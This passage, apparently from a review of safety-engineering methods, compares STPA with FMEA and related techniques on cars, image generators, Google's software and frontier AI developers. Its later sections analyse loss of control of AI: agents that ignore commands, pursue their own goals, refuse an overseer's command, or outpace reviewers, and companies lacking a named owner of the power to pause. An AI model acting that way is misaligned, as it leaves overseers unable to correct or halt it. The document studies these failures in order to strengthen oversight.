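In one of the eight, the car fails to switch from automatic to manual braking when the driver tries to take over. In another, an attacker impersonates one of the system's sensors. An analyst following Leveson and Thomas's handbook could have found both, since it covers commands that do not take effect and forged signals. The omissions are probably due to the analyst rather than the method. But the result of an STPA depends on who does it, so a company that commissions one cannot assume it will include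 everything an FMEA would have found.

STPA's additions included three hazards in which the car brakes unnecessarily, the kind of entry its third step is designed to produce. The researchers found no equivalent in the FMEA. However, they give false activation of the brakes as a sample failure when explaining how FMEA works, so their matching may depend partly on how each analyst worded an entry.

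Neither analyst recorded a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but the system begins by warning a driver and waiting for a response. After many false warnings, a driver might ignore a real one, much as the physicians did in the sepsis example. Two methods can therefore agree and still miss the same hazards, especially if the analysts work from the same technical documents.

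STPA and FMEA took about the same time, according to an estimate the researchers made afterwards. They found no major difference in the types of hazards the two methods identified. FMEA found many software problems, although its critics often say it cannot. STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed and corrupted messages. The researchers concluded that the methods complemented each other.

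FMEA also ranked its findings, which STPA does not do. The analyst scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores. The failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, and the impersonated sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Sulaman and colleagues warn that such scores can be misleading, because the impersonated sensor is just as severe as the braking failure. Its low score depends on the assumption that an attack is unlikely.

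Each method had only one analyst, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from the effect of the person using it. The FMEA analyst had about 20 years of industry experience, while the STPA analyst had about five years in research. A later study, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines what could go wrong with each function of a system. It concluded that STPA was the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive systems.

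### FMEA and STPA on image generators

The closest test on an AI system is the 2023 study of image generators by Rismani and colleagues. They applied both STPA and FMEA at the same three points, from data processing to an artist's use.

For the FMEA, they divided each process into steps or functions and listed the ways each could fail. For example, a step meant to remove sensitive data might remove nothing, let some of the data through, remove too much, or do something nobody intended. For each failure, the analyst recorded an effect, a cause and a control that might detect the problem. The analyst then ranked the failures by multiplying the same three scores as in the braking study, using the car industry's scales from 1 to 10.

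| Point of analysis | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 | A filter lets some sensitive data through | Filtering requirements reach the product team too late |
| Model integration | 14 | 16 | A prompt filter does not work for Arabic written in Latin letters | New filters are not ready when the product launches |
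| An artist's use | 11 | 9 | Artists cannot enter prompts in their own language | The client gives the filmmaker requirements late |

Both totals are 47, but this does not mean that the methods performed equally well. The researchers did not try to make either list complete, and a failure mode is a different unit from an unsafe control action. They also did not match the lists entry by entry, so the totals do not show how many problems both methods found.

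FMEA is a method for analysing component failures, but it also did well on social harms. The researchers judged that 12 of the 22 failures in data processing had clear social or ethical implications. FMEA also led them to consider that a filter could work for one group and fail for another. For example, a prompt filter based on one group's social norms might block ordinary words that another group uses.

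FMEA and STPA both revealed that the language filter removes new English words. The additional problems revealed by STPA were mainly between people, such as the late filtering requirements. Rismani and colleagues conclude that FMEA was especially thorough on processes, while STPA led them to examine interactions.

Some of this difference comes from how they set up the analyses. They took the steps for the data FMEA from a public description that lists six filters but not the people who decide what to filter. If they had added a step called "obtain the filtering requirements", late requirements would have been an obvious failure. They also limited the FMEA of the artist's work to entering prompts, generating images and choosing among them. This left out the steps in which the filmmaker shares the storyboard with the client and responds to feedback, so the FMEA had little chance of finding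 problems with the client.

STPA still has an advantage here, because an analyst has to draw the people who give instructions before starting the analysis, whereas an analyst using FMEA has to think of including them. The two methods also treat feedback differently. One FMEA entry concerns prompt filters that fail to recognise new inappropriate words, and its suggested control is for the product team to watch for users' complaints. But a user who wanted an offensive picture and got one has no reason to complain. An analyst using STPA would have to consider whether that feedback ever reaches the team.

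The same lead author did both analyses, taking 10 to 12 hours for each method at each point. This removes the difference in experience that affected Sulaman's comparison, but anything the author noticed during one analysis could carry over to the other. The methods may therefore look more alike than they would if different analysts had applied them.

Rismani and colleagues do not recommend one method over the other. They suggest that the people who run a process, such as the team that prepares the data, could do an FMEA of it themselves. An STPA needs someone who knows how several teams and models fit together. The researchers would start the STPA earlier, because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a single part.

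### Google's pilot

Google has used STPA to prevent outages in its own software. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes how the company's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, had usually worked. The engineers traced how each component depended on others, wrote a report after an outage, and looked for patterns across many such reports. With these methods, engineers learn mainly from past outages.

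The best-known figures on how much work an analysis takes come from a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reports that two engineers worked on it part time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part time" meant half their working hours, the analysis took five months of one person's time, which seems like little work if it can prevent four major incidents.

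However, the figure of four is a judgement made in hindsight. A Google presentation published by USENIX (2025) uses the example of a closed road that Google Maps does not mark as closed. Suppose an analyst had written "the system does not publish a closure when a road is closed" while the software was still being designed. That line would look like an obvious warning after an incident, but beforehand it might have been one of several hundred. Somebody would have had to pick it out, find the cause and make a change that worked, with a less detailed design to go on.

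The figure is also hard to apply to AI harm. People usually notice an outage quickly and agree that it is bad, and engineers can read and rewrite the software that caused it. An opioid risk score may lead a patient in pain never to return to the clinic, and the harm may go unnoticed. Even if someone notices, the developers may not be able to find the part of the model responsible. Four prevented outages are therefore weak evidence of how many harms of that kind the same effort would prevent.

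The pilot suggests a better test. A company with a long record of outages could give analysts an old design, withhold the incident reports, and count how many of the later outages they anticipated. A second team could do the same with FMEA. The company would also have to count the findings that never led to an outage, since these also take time to investigate.

Google has at least continued to invest in the method. Google says it began training employees in 2021 with a class of about 40, and that its analysts have since found unknown problems and fixed them before they could cause outages. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one of the workshop's organisers has spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of the company's critical systems. The Prodcast's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes how Google has been adapting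 STPA to make it more practical and efficient for commercial software. These accounts are reasonable evidence that people at Google consider the work worth its cost, but weaker evidence of how much the company has saved, because they come from Google and its staff.

The delay that follows an STPA can cost far more than the analysts' time. Leveson describes an early STPA of an American missile defence system, done shortly before deployment. Two people unfamiliar with the system spent five months on it and found so many ways the system could launch an interceptor by accident that deployment was delayed for six months. An earlier analysis might have avoided much of that delay. The Google presentation makes the same case for software, arguing that most flaws enter during design but engineers find them later, when they cost more to fix.

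*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* adds that a company could reuse much of its first analysis, such as the control structure, for other threats and products. Later analyses would then take less work, but any error in the original diagram would carry over to them.

### Language models as analysts

Language models offer another way to reduce the work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue that developers of ordinary products rarely analyse hazards because it takes too long and requires expertise they lack. They propose having a language model draft most of an STPA while people make the important decisions.

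Their example is an assistant that recommends hiking trails, inspired by an existing product. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and worked through the following steps:

1. The model suggested people and organisations with an interest in the assistant. The final list had 20, including hikers, developers, local businesses and the organisations that manage trails.
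2. For each one, it suggested values and turned them into losses, for a total of 145.
3. It listed several hazards for each loss, for a total of 1,159. This took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.
4. It merged similar hazards, with a person deciding how broad each one should be. This left 50.
5. It proposed 10 to 15 controls for each hazard. The researchers chose three hazards, selected and combined some of the controls, and drew a control structure.
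6. It went through the ways in which a control action could be unsafe and suggested causes. The researchers present the results for one action, in which data scientists change the model or its instructions.

The process exposed a weakness in the researchers' own design. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the assistant, but nothing ensured that anyone would look at it regularly or keep responding after many notifications. The analysis needed few resources and produced a useful result about the people around the model, where STPA is supposed to help.

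Other parts of the output fall short of Leveson and Thomas's standards. Fifty hazards is far more than they recommend, and several are missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard, rather than dangerous states. One of the unsafe control actions is essentially that data scientists upgrade the model too early, without enough analysis, but it doesn't specify when an upgrade would be dangerous. A more useful entry might be that the data scientists switch to a new model that omits trail closures from its answers while a trail is closed after a landslide.

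Merging hazards into one list can also obscure a danger. One merged hazard, which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without the analysis, is that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. This combines damage to habitats with danger to hikers, which need different remedies. A map of protected areas would help protect habitats but would not keep hikers out of a storm. The researchers chose to develop three other hazards further (poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and users' inability to withdraw consent), so they did not design a control for the hazard most likely to kill someone.

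One control the model suggested for poor personalisation was to let users connect their social media or fitness accounts. The researchers considered this easy and potentially effective. However, it would give the assistant much more personal data, which would make the problem of withdrawing consent more serious. An analyst has to check each control against the other hazards, and a model that handles hazards one at a time may not do this unless told to.

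When a model can write a thousand hazards in minutes, most of the remaining work is checking them. Reading 1,159 entries at one minute each would take more than 19 hours, longer than Rismani's lead author spent on an entire STPA at one point in the image-generator study. Merging the entries first saves time, but the reviewer then has to trust that the merging removed nothing important. A reviewer with little safety experience may also judge the list by its length and not notice what is missing.

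A language model can't supply facts about a particular company unless someone provides them. Rismani and colleagues learned from their interviews how teams divided the work. Without those interviews, a language model could have drawn a plausible diagram of a typical company, but it could not have identified which team was overloaded or who never saw the filter's results. It is better suited to the third step, which mostly involves applying a fixed checklist to a finished diagram.

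*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* similarly argues that STPA should be easier to automate than an open-ended discussion of risks, because it divides the work into small, clearly defined tasks and leaves a record that people can check. The same is true of other systematic methods, including FMEA. The paper also cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who studied the use of language models to write arguments that a system is safe and concluded that such uses should count as experimental until further research shows they are valid.

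Hong and colleagues offer their example only to illustrate what is possible. They do not compare the model's entries with those of experienced analysts or measure how many were wrong or missing. A proper test would give the model and a team of analysts the same documents about a system, and have experts grade the entries without knowing which came from the model. The system's incidents should have happened after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model may repeat an accident report from that data. The test should also record how long people spent correcting the model's draft, since an analysis that costs two dollars to generate may still need a week of an engineer's time before anyone can rely on it.

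## Analyses of frontier developers from public documents

Unlike an insulin pump, a general-purpose model has no single job for which an analyst can list what might go wrong. Khlaaf doubted that anyone could assess such a model without first limiting its use. The first people to apply STPA to large language models therefore started from a particular use.

In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024), Schulker, a data scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considered a tool that would answer military planners' questions about orders more than 100 pages long. He pointed out that developers already had plenty of advice on AI safety but no way to tell which of it mattered for their tool, and suggested that STPA could help.

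In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) studied language models that look up documents before answering. They worked for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, in support of a testing office at the US Department of Defense. They found that even experts struggled to list hazards from scratch, and that long lists soon overwhelmed the people who had to set priorities. They settled on six general scenarios, such as a poor answer that nobody notices, or a user who relies on the system too much or too little.

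Other researchers studied the companies that build the models. As early as 2023, Koessler and Schuett outlined an STPA of a training run. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applied the method to a model used inside a company and argued that developers can use the results to check a safety case for gaps. Two later papers, from December 2025 and June 2026, examine how people could lose control of such systems.

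Both papers were written without inside access to a frontier developer. For their analysis of image generators, Rismani and colleagues could ask developers whom they worked with and who made the decisions. An outsider studying a frontier developer has its safety framework, its reports on its models and the laws that apply to it. From these, the outsider can learn which safeguards and powers the company describes, but seldom whether a team is overloaded or whether anyone has ever used a particular power.

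### Sorting the causes of lost control

"Loss of control" has several meanings in AI safety. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from STAMP, under which people have lost control of a system when it operates outside its safety constraints. This covers anything from a chatbot's error to a catastrophe, and it also covers the aircraft in the brake example.

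The definitions can also give different results for the same event. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI understands the situation better than its overseers do and refuses a command that would make the system unsafe. This is a loss of control under the European definition, because people can no longer reliably direct the model, but not under the STAMP definition, because the refusal keeps the system within its constraints. Barrett and colleagues list it among their loss scenarios anyway. An analyst who wants to include such cases should probably write a separate constraint that the AI must obey its overseers, and then decide whether to allow any exceptions.

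The control structure is deliberately simple, with a human controller overseeing a process that includes an AI. Barrett and colleagues consider only the period when the system is in operation, and they sort the causes by the part of the loop where each one arises:

| Part of the loop | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision rules | The constraints are missing, vague or out of date, or the controller acts too slowly or is unwilling to act | A company knows it should take a system offline but depends on the revenue |
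| The controller's process model | The controller is wrong about the AI's goals, abilities or behaviour in new conditions | Overseers use safeguards designed for a weaker model |
| The controlled process | The AI does not carry out some or all commands | The AI obeys only when a command does not interfere with its own goals |
| The paths for commands and feedback | Commands or information arrive late, in the wrong form or not at all | The AI treats a genuine command as coming from an impostor |

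Leveson and Thomas's handbook already divides the loop in this way. The new part is a table that links each kind of failure to characteristics of AI, such as deception or speed. Safety engineers looking for loss scenarios can use it to trace a failure back to possible causes, and policymakers can use it to see which failures a particular characteristic might lead to.

Some scenarios fit more than one class. The main text places an AI that pursues its own goals under the controlled process, but the table places it under failures of the controller's process model. These are two scenarios with different remedies. If the overseers never order a shutdown because they believe the AI shares their goals, they need better information about the AI. If they order a shutdown and the AI ignores the order, they need a way to shut it down that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

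### A worked example: flagging bomb threats

Barrett and colleagues test the table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, compare the flags with information from other sources, and update the agent. One unsafe control action is failing to take an inadequate agent out of operation.

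In one scenario, the overseers add a keyword, such as a new slang term for explosives, and the agent changes its behaviour in ways they did not expect. It starts flagging conversations that contain the term but becomes less likely to flag threats worded in other ways. The overseers check some conversations that include the term, see that the update worked, and leave the agent running.

The overseers might also miss the mistake when they sample unflagged conversations. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 contains a real threat and they read 500 at random, they have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. The feedback is accurate, but it gives them almost no information about rare errors. An engineer might require the agency to test every update on a set of staged threats with varied wording.

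Barrett and colleagues report that the table was straightforward to use and that many of its rows applied to the case. But they invented the case, and they did not compare their results with those of an analyst working without the table. A ready-made list makes it easier to get started, which Charnetzki and Pomales found difficult, but an analyst may not look beyond the list.

The simple loop leaves out much of what a frontier developer would worry about, including groups of AI agents, AI systems that control other systems or modify their own training, malicious people, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these limits and also leave alignment aside.

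They consider a more basic objection, that people may be unable to control a sufficiently advanced AI at all. If so, no diagram of a control structure would describe a workable system. They reply that trying to draw one could show designers that they should not build the system. This is a reasonable use of STPA as long as the analysts look for evidence that each control would work, because a diagram with an arrow labelled "shutdown" can make an uncontrollable system look controllable.

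### A generic developer and its coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues studied a more specific situation, in which a frontier developer's own staff use an AI agent to write code. This gives the general-purpose model a definite job, and a sensitive one, because the agent can change the company's software and possibly the systems used to train and test models. The researchers define loss of control here as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

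The company is a composite. Carlucci and colleagues drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on individual models, and enacted law. They assumed that the company already had substantial safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring and human review of code, and considered what could still go wrong. They used three methods:

| Method | What the researchers looked for | What they modelled |
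|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Missing or inconsistent parts in the published plan for controlling the agent | 15 controllers: 6 human, 5 AI and 4 automated security mechanisms |
| STPA | Ways that control actions could be unsafe | 3 controllers: the safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Ways that ordinary variation in people's work could add up to danger | 6 activities, such as writing code and setting policies |

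The STPA lists six losses: intellectual property, the integrity of the company's ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue or shareholder value, its legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure or code. The eight hazards include an agent having more permissions than its task requires and an agent working faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.

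The list of losses does not include human deaths. Carlucci and colleagues explain that they wrote it from the developer's point of view, and that harm to society is a loss for a higher-level stakeholder. They argue that including such harm would blur the system boundary. But Leveson and Thomas allow for losses outside the boundary, such as deaths in a town near a nuclear plant. A regulator who commissioned the same analysis would probably put deaths first, and might then look for hazards that a company concerned with its revenue would overlook.

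### Powers and duties with no named owner

Cody Fleming developed STECA at MIT for systems that exist only as a written concept. Analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers can coordinate. Frontier developers don't publish such a concept, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from public sources.

The first pass of the analysis used only company documents and enacted law, and recorded a gap wherever those sources lacked information. The second pass compared the resulting requirements with outside research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and classed each requirement as supported, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" became something the company should disclose.

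The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Companies had published a fair amount about day-to-day enforcement, and most of the gaps there concerned whether the safeguards could keep up with the speed and volume of the agent's work. They had published much less about who sets policy and coordinates the teams. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent can access
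- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it each quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53 requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. A company can comply without telling the public which employee writes the report, so a missing job title is weak evidence of a missing safeguard. The power to pause a model is more important, because people may have to use it quickly and against the wishes of colleagues who rely on the model.

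The researchers also found that a senior safety officer can widen deployment by letting staff use a model temporarily before a full audit, but that no one has a matching stated power to narrow it. Their own table weakens this contrast because it gives the same officer authority over "scaling decisions", which include restricting the scope of deployment. The clearest gap is that no specific person is responsible for withdrawing a model that staff are already using.

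Suppose the officer approves a model for three weeks of internal use while the auditors finish their work. In the second week, the auditors find a problem. They can inform the officer, but by now several teams depend on the model and each asks for a few more days. If no one has the job of withdrawing the model, the temporary approval may continue by default.

The table also lists no feedback for either of the officer's decisions, which in STAMP is at least as important a gap. The power to restrict deployment is of little use if the officer does not learn that a restriction is needed.

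Naming an owner would still leave open who has the final say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies, recommends, among other things, that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group and that Anthropic reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. An analyst could include both issues in a control structure by placing the executives above the safety staff and considering when the executives might overrule a decision to stop.

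### A stop command that comes too late

In the STPA, one unsafe control action is that the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues give organisational delay as one possible cause. The team correctly recognises that it should act, but the company takes so long to decide that the command no longer helps.

The gap in the published powers suggests how this could happen. Suppose an agent working overnight starts rewriting files unrelated to its task. An engineer on the oversight team sees a warning and concludes that someone should stop the agent. But stopping it would disrupt another team's project, and she isn't sure who can authorise that. The project's manager refers her to the safety officer, but the safety officer is asleep.

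An hour later she gets permission and stops the agent. If it made a change every two minutes, it has made 30 more since she saw the warning, and other programs may already be using them. The warning was accurate and the stop command worked, but the company still has to find and reverse the changes. Until it does, its staff cannot be sure what their software will do.

Carlucci and colleagues wrote three levels of constraint for each hazard. The first prevents the hazard, the second returns the system to a safe state, and the third repairs the damage after a loss. If an agent outpaces its overseers, the second-level constraint is to slow the agent or hold back its output until they catch up. In the example, the 30 changes would have waited in a queue while the engineer looked for someone to approve the stop.

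The published table links the late stop to three other hazards (excessive permissions, output that nobody has independently verified, and safeguards that don't match the model's abilities) but not to this one. A safety team that followed only those links could miss the constraint that fits best.

The scenarios also show the limits of an STPA based on public documents. With help from a language model, the researchers wrote about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into 35 general types. One type, "procedural delay", resembles the bare factors that Leveson and Thomas warn against, because it doesn't specify who has to approve what or how long approval takes. Someone inside the company could fill in those details and find out whether an engineer on the night shift would have to wait.

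### Safeguards that wear down

FRAM covers changes that involve no single bad decision. Carlucci and colleagues used it to describe four patterns. In one, a company makes many small adjustments to its safeguards over several months. Each is sensible, but all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so together they weaken several safeguards. For example, if an agent starts submitting four times as many changes while the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets a quarter as much attention as before, even though the rule that a person must review the code hasn't changed.

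The other patterns can be just as undramatic. The company may upgrade its model overnight while its safeguards still suit the old one. Staff may gradually come to judge the agent's work against its own earlier work. Or reviewers may read the agent's explanation of a change and then look in the code for confirmation instead of forming their own view.

STPA can include such changes too, since Leveson's theory predicts that safeguards will drift, but only if an analyst thinks to write the scenario. FRAM is designed for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how companies intend them to work. It also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately works against the safeguards.

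Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. Reporting the discarded patterns makes the remaining four somewhat more credible, because it shows that the method did not turn every suspicion into a finding.

### What public documents can support

A company may have safeguards that its public documents don't mention. For example, an internal handbook may name the person who can pause a model, and the company may have good reasons not to publish it. Carlucci and colleagues accept this but argue that the omission is itself a finding, especially where the law imposes a duty and outsiders might expect to be able to check that the company fulfils it. They also treated universal industry practices as present even when no document mentioned them.

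This reply supports a conclusion about disclosure. It does not show that any developer is badly run, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Their composite could make a real company look better than it is, because it combines safeguards from several sources and, as they note, no developer necessarily has all of them.

More disclosure would help, but a detailed account of a company's safeguards could also help someone get around them. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures and show the full data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could check how long a company takes to act on a warning, or how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated, neither of which appears in a safety framework.

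The hazards are also unranked, so a company with limited time can't tell where to start. The researchers chose not to rank them, arguing that estimating likelihood and severity requires data that only developers have, and that figures based on public documents would look more precise than they are. Ranking by the listed losses would not help much either, because all eight hazards threaten the company's reputation and seven threaten human control over its infrastructure or code.

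Charnetzki and Pomales show how people who know more about a particular use could set priorities. They propose having AI specialists rate the likelihood of each of their six scenarios and users rate the effect on their work. In a fictional business example, a poor answer that nobody notices was rated high on both likelihood and effect, while unacceptable content in response to an innocent request was rated low on both. The ratings are only illustrative, but a frontier developer could divide the work in the same way.

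Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts might have produced different findings, although others can check their written record. Much depends on the level of detail, and they modelled fifteen controllers for one method and three for another. They kept the STPA diagram small to make it manageable, and describe the results as exploratory. The work has not been independently replicated. Sean Fillingham worked on this paper and the one from December 2025, and both teams thank Mylius for his advice.

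A written record is useful only if someone competent examines it. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The STPA had disappointed its sponsor even though the team was very talented. The paper also discusses how auditors can use J3307, a standard for STPA that the engineering body SAE International published in 2025. Such a standard gives reviewers a firmer basis than personal taste for judging an analysis.

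### Who uses STPA on general-purpose AI

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published an STPA of its own general-purpose models, and no regulator or standards body appears to have reported doing one. In June 2025, Mylius wrote that frontier companies did not describe any structured approach to hazard analysis in detail. Companies may use STPA privately, so the lack of published analyses calls for the same caution as the gaps in their safety frameworks.

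Google comes closest among the developers, because it builds frontier models and uses STPA on its other software. But its page about STAMP does not mention its AI models. Two of its employees, Klein and Holthaus, helped teach an STPA class at MIT in March 2026. The exercise in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) concerns software outages.

At the same workshop, Negri (2026) presented *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, which describes a design that Amazon Robotics derived from STPA. The design, still in development at the time, adds a safety supervisor to robots that use AI to do a specific job.

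The closest government example is MITRE's work for the Department of Defense, which applies STPA to systems built on large language models. It examines how people use those systems, not how a frontier developer trains or controls the underlying model. Charnetzki and Pomales illustrated their approach with a fictional case and said the team was still piloting it. Schulker's earlier talk, which the department also funded, carries a notice that it does not represent the government's position.

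Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo (2024), in *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, proposed using STAMP to create tools that would trace an AI system's actions to the organisation responsible. Chatzimichailidou had previously helped introduce STPA into the risk management process that European railways must follow. That process doesn't prescribe particular techniques, and the researchers, who had not yet analysed an AI system, suggested that STPA could fit into the EU's AI rules in a similar way.

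The standards are also at an early stage. J3307 explains how to carry out an STPA in any industry but is not specific to AI. According to Carlucci and colleagues, general-purpose AI still had no established risk management standard in June 2026, so a developer using STPA would have to decide for itself how much analysis was enough.
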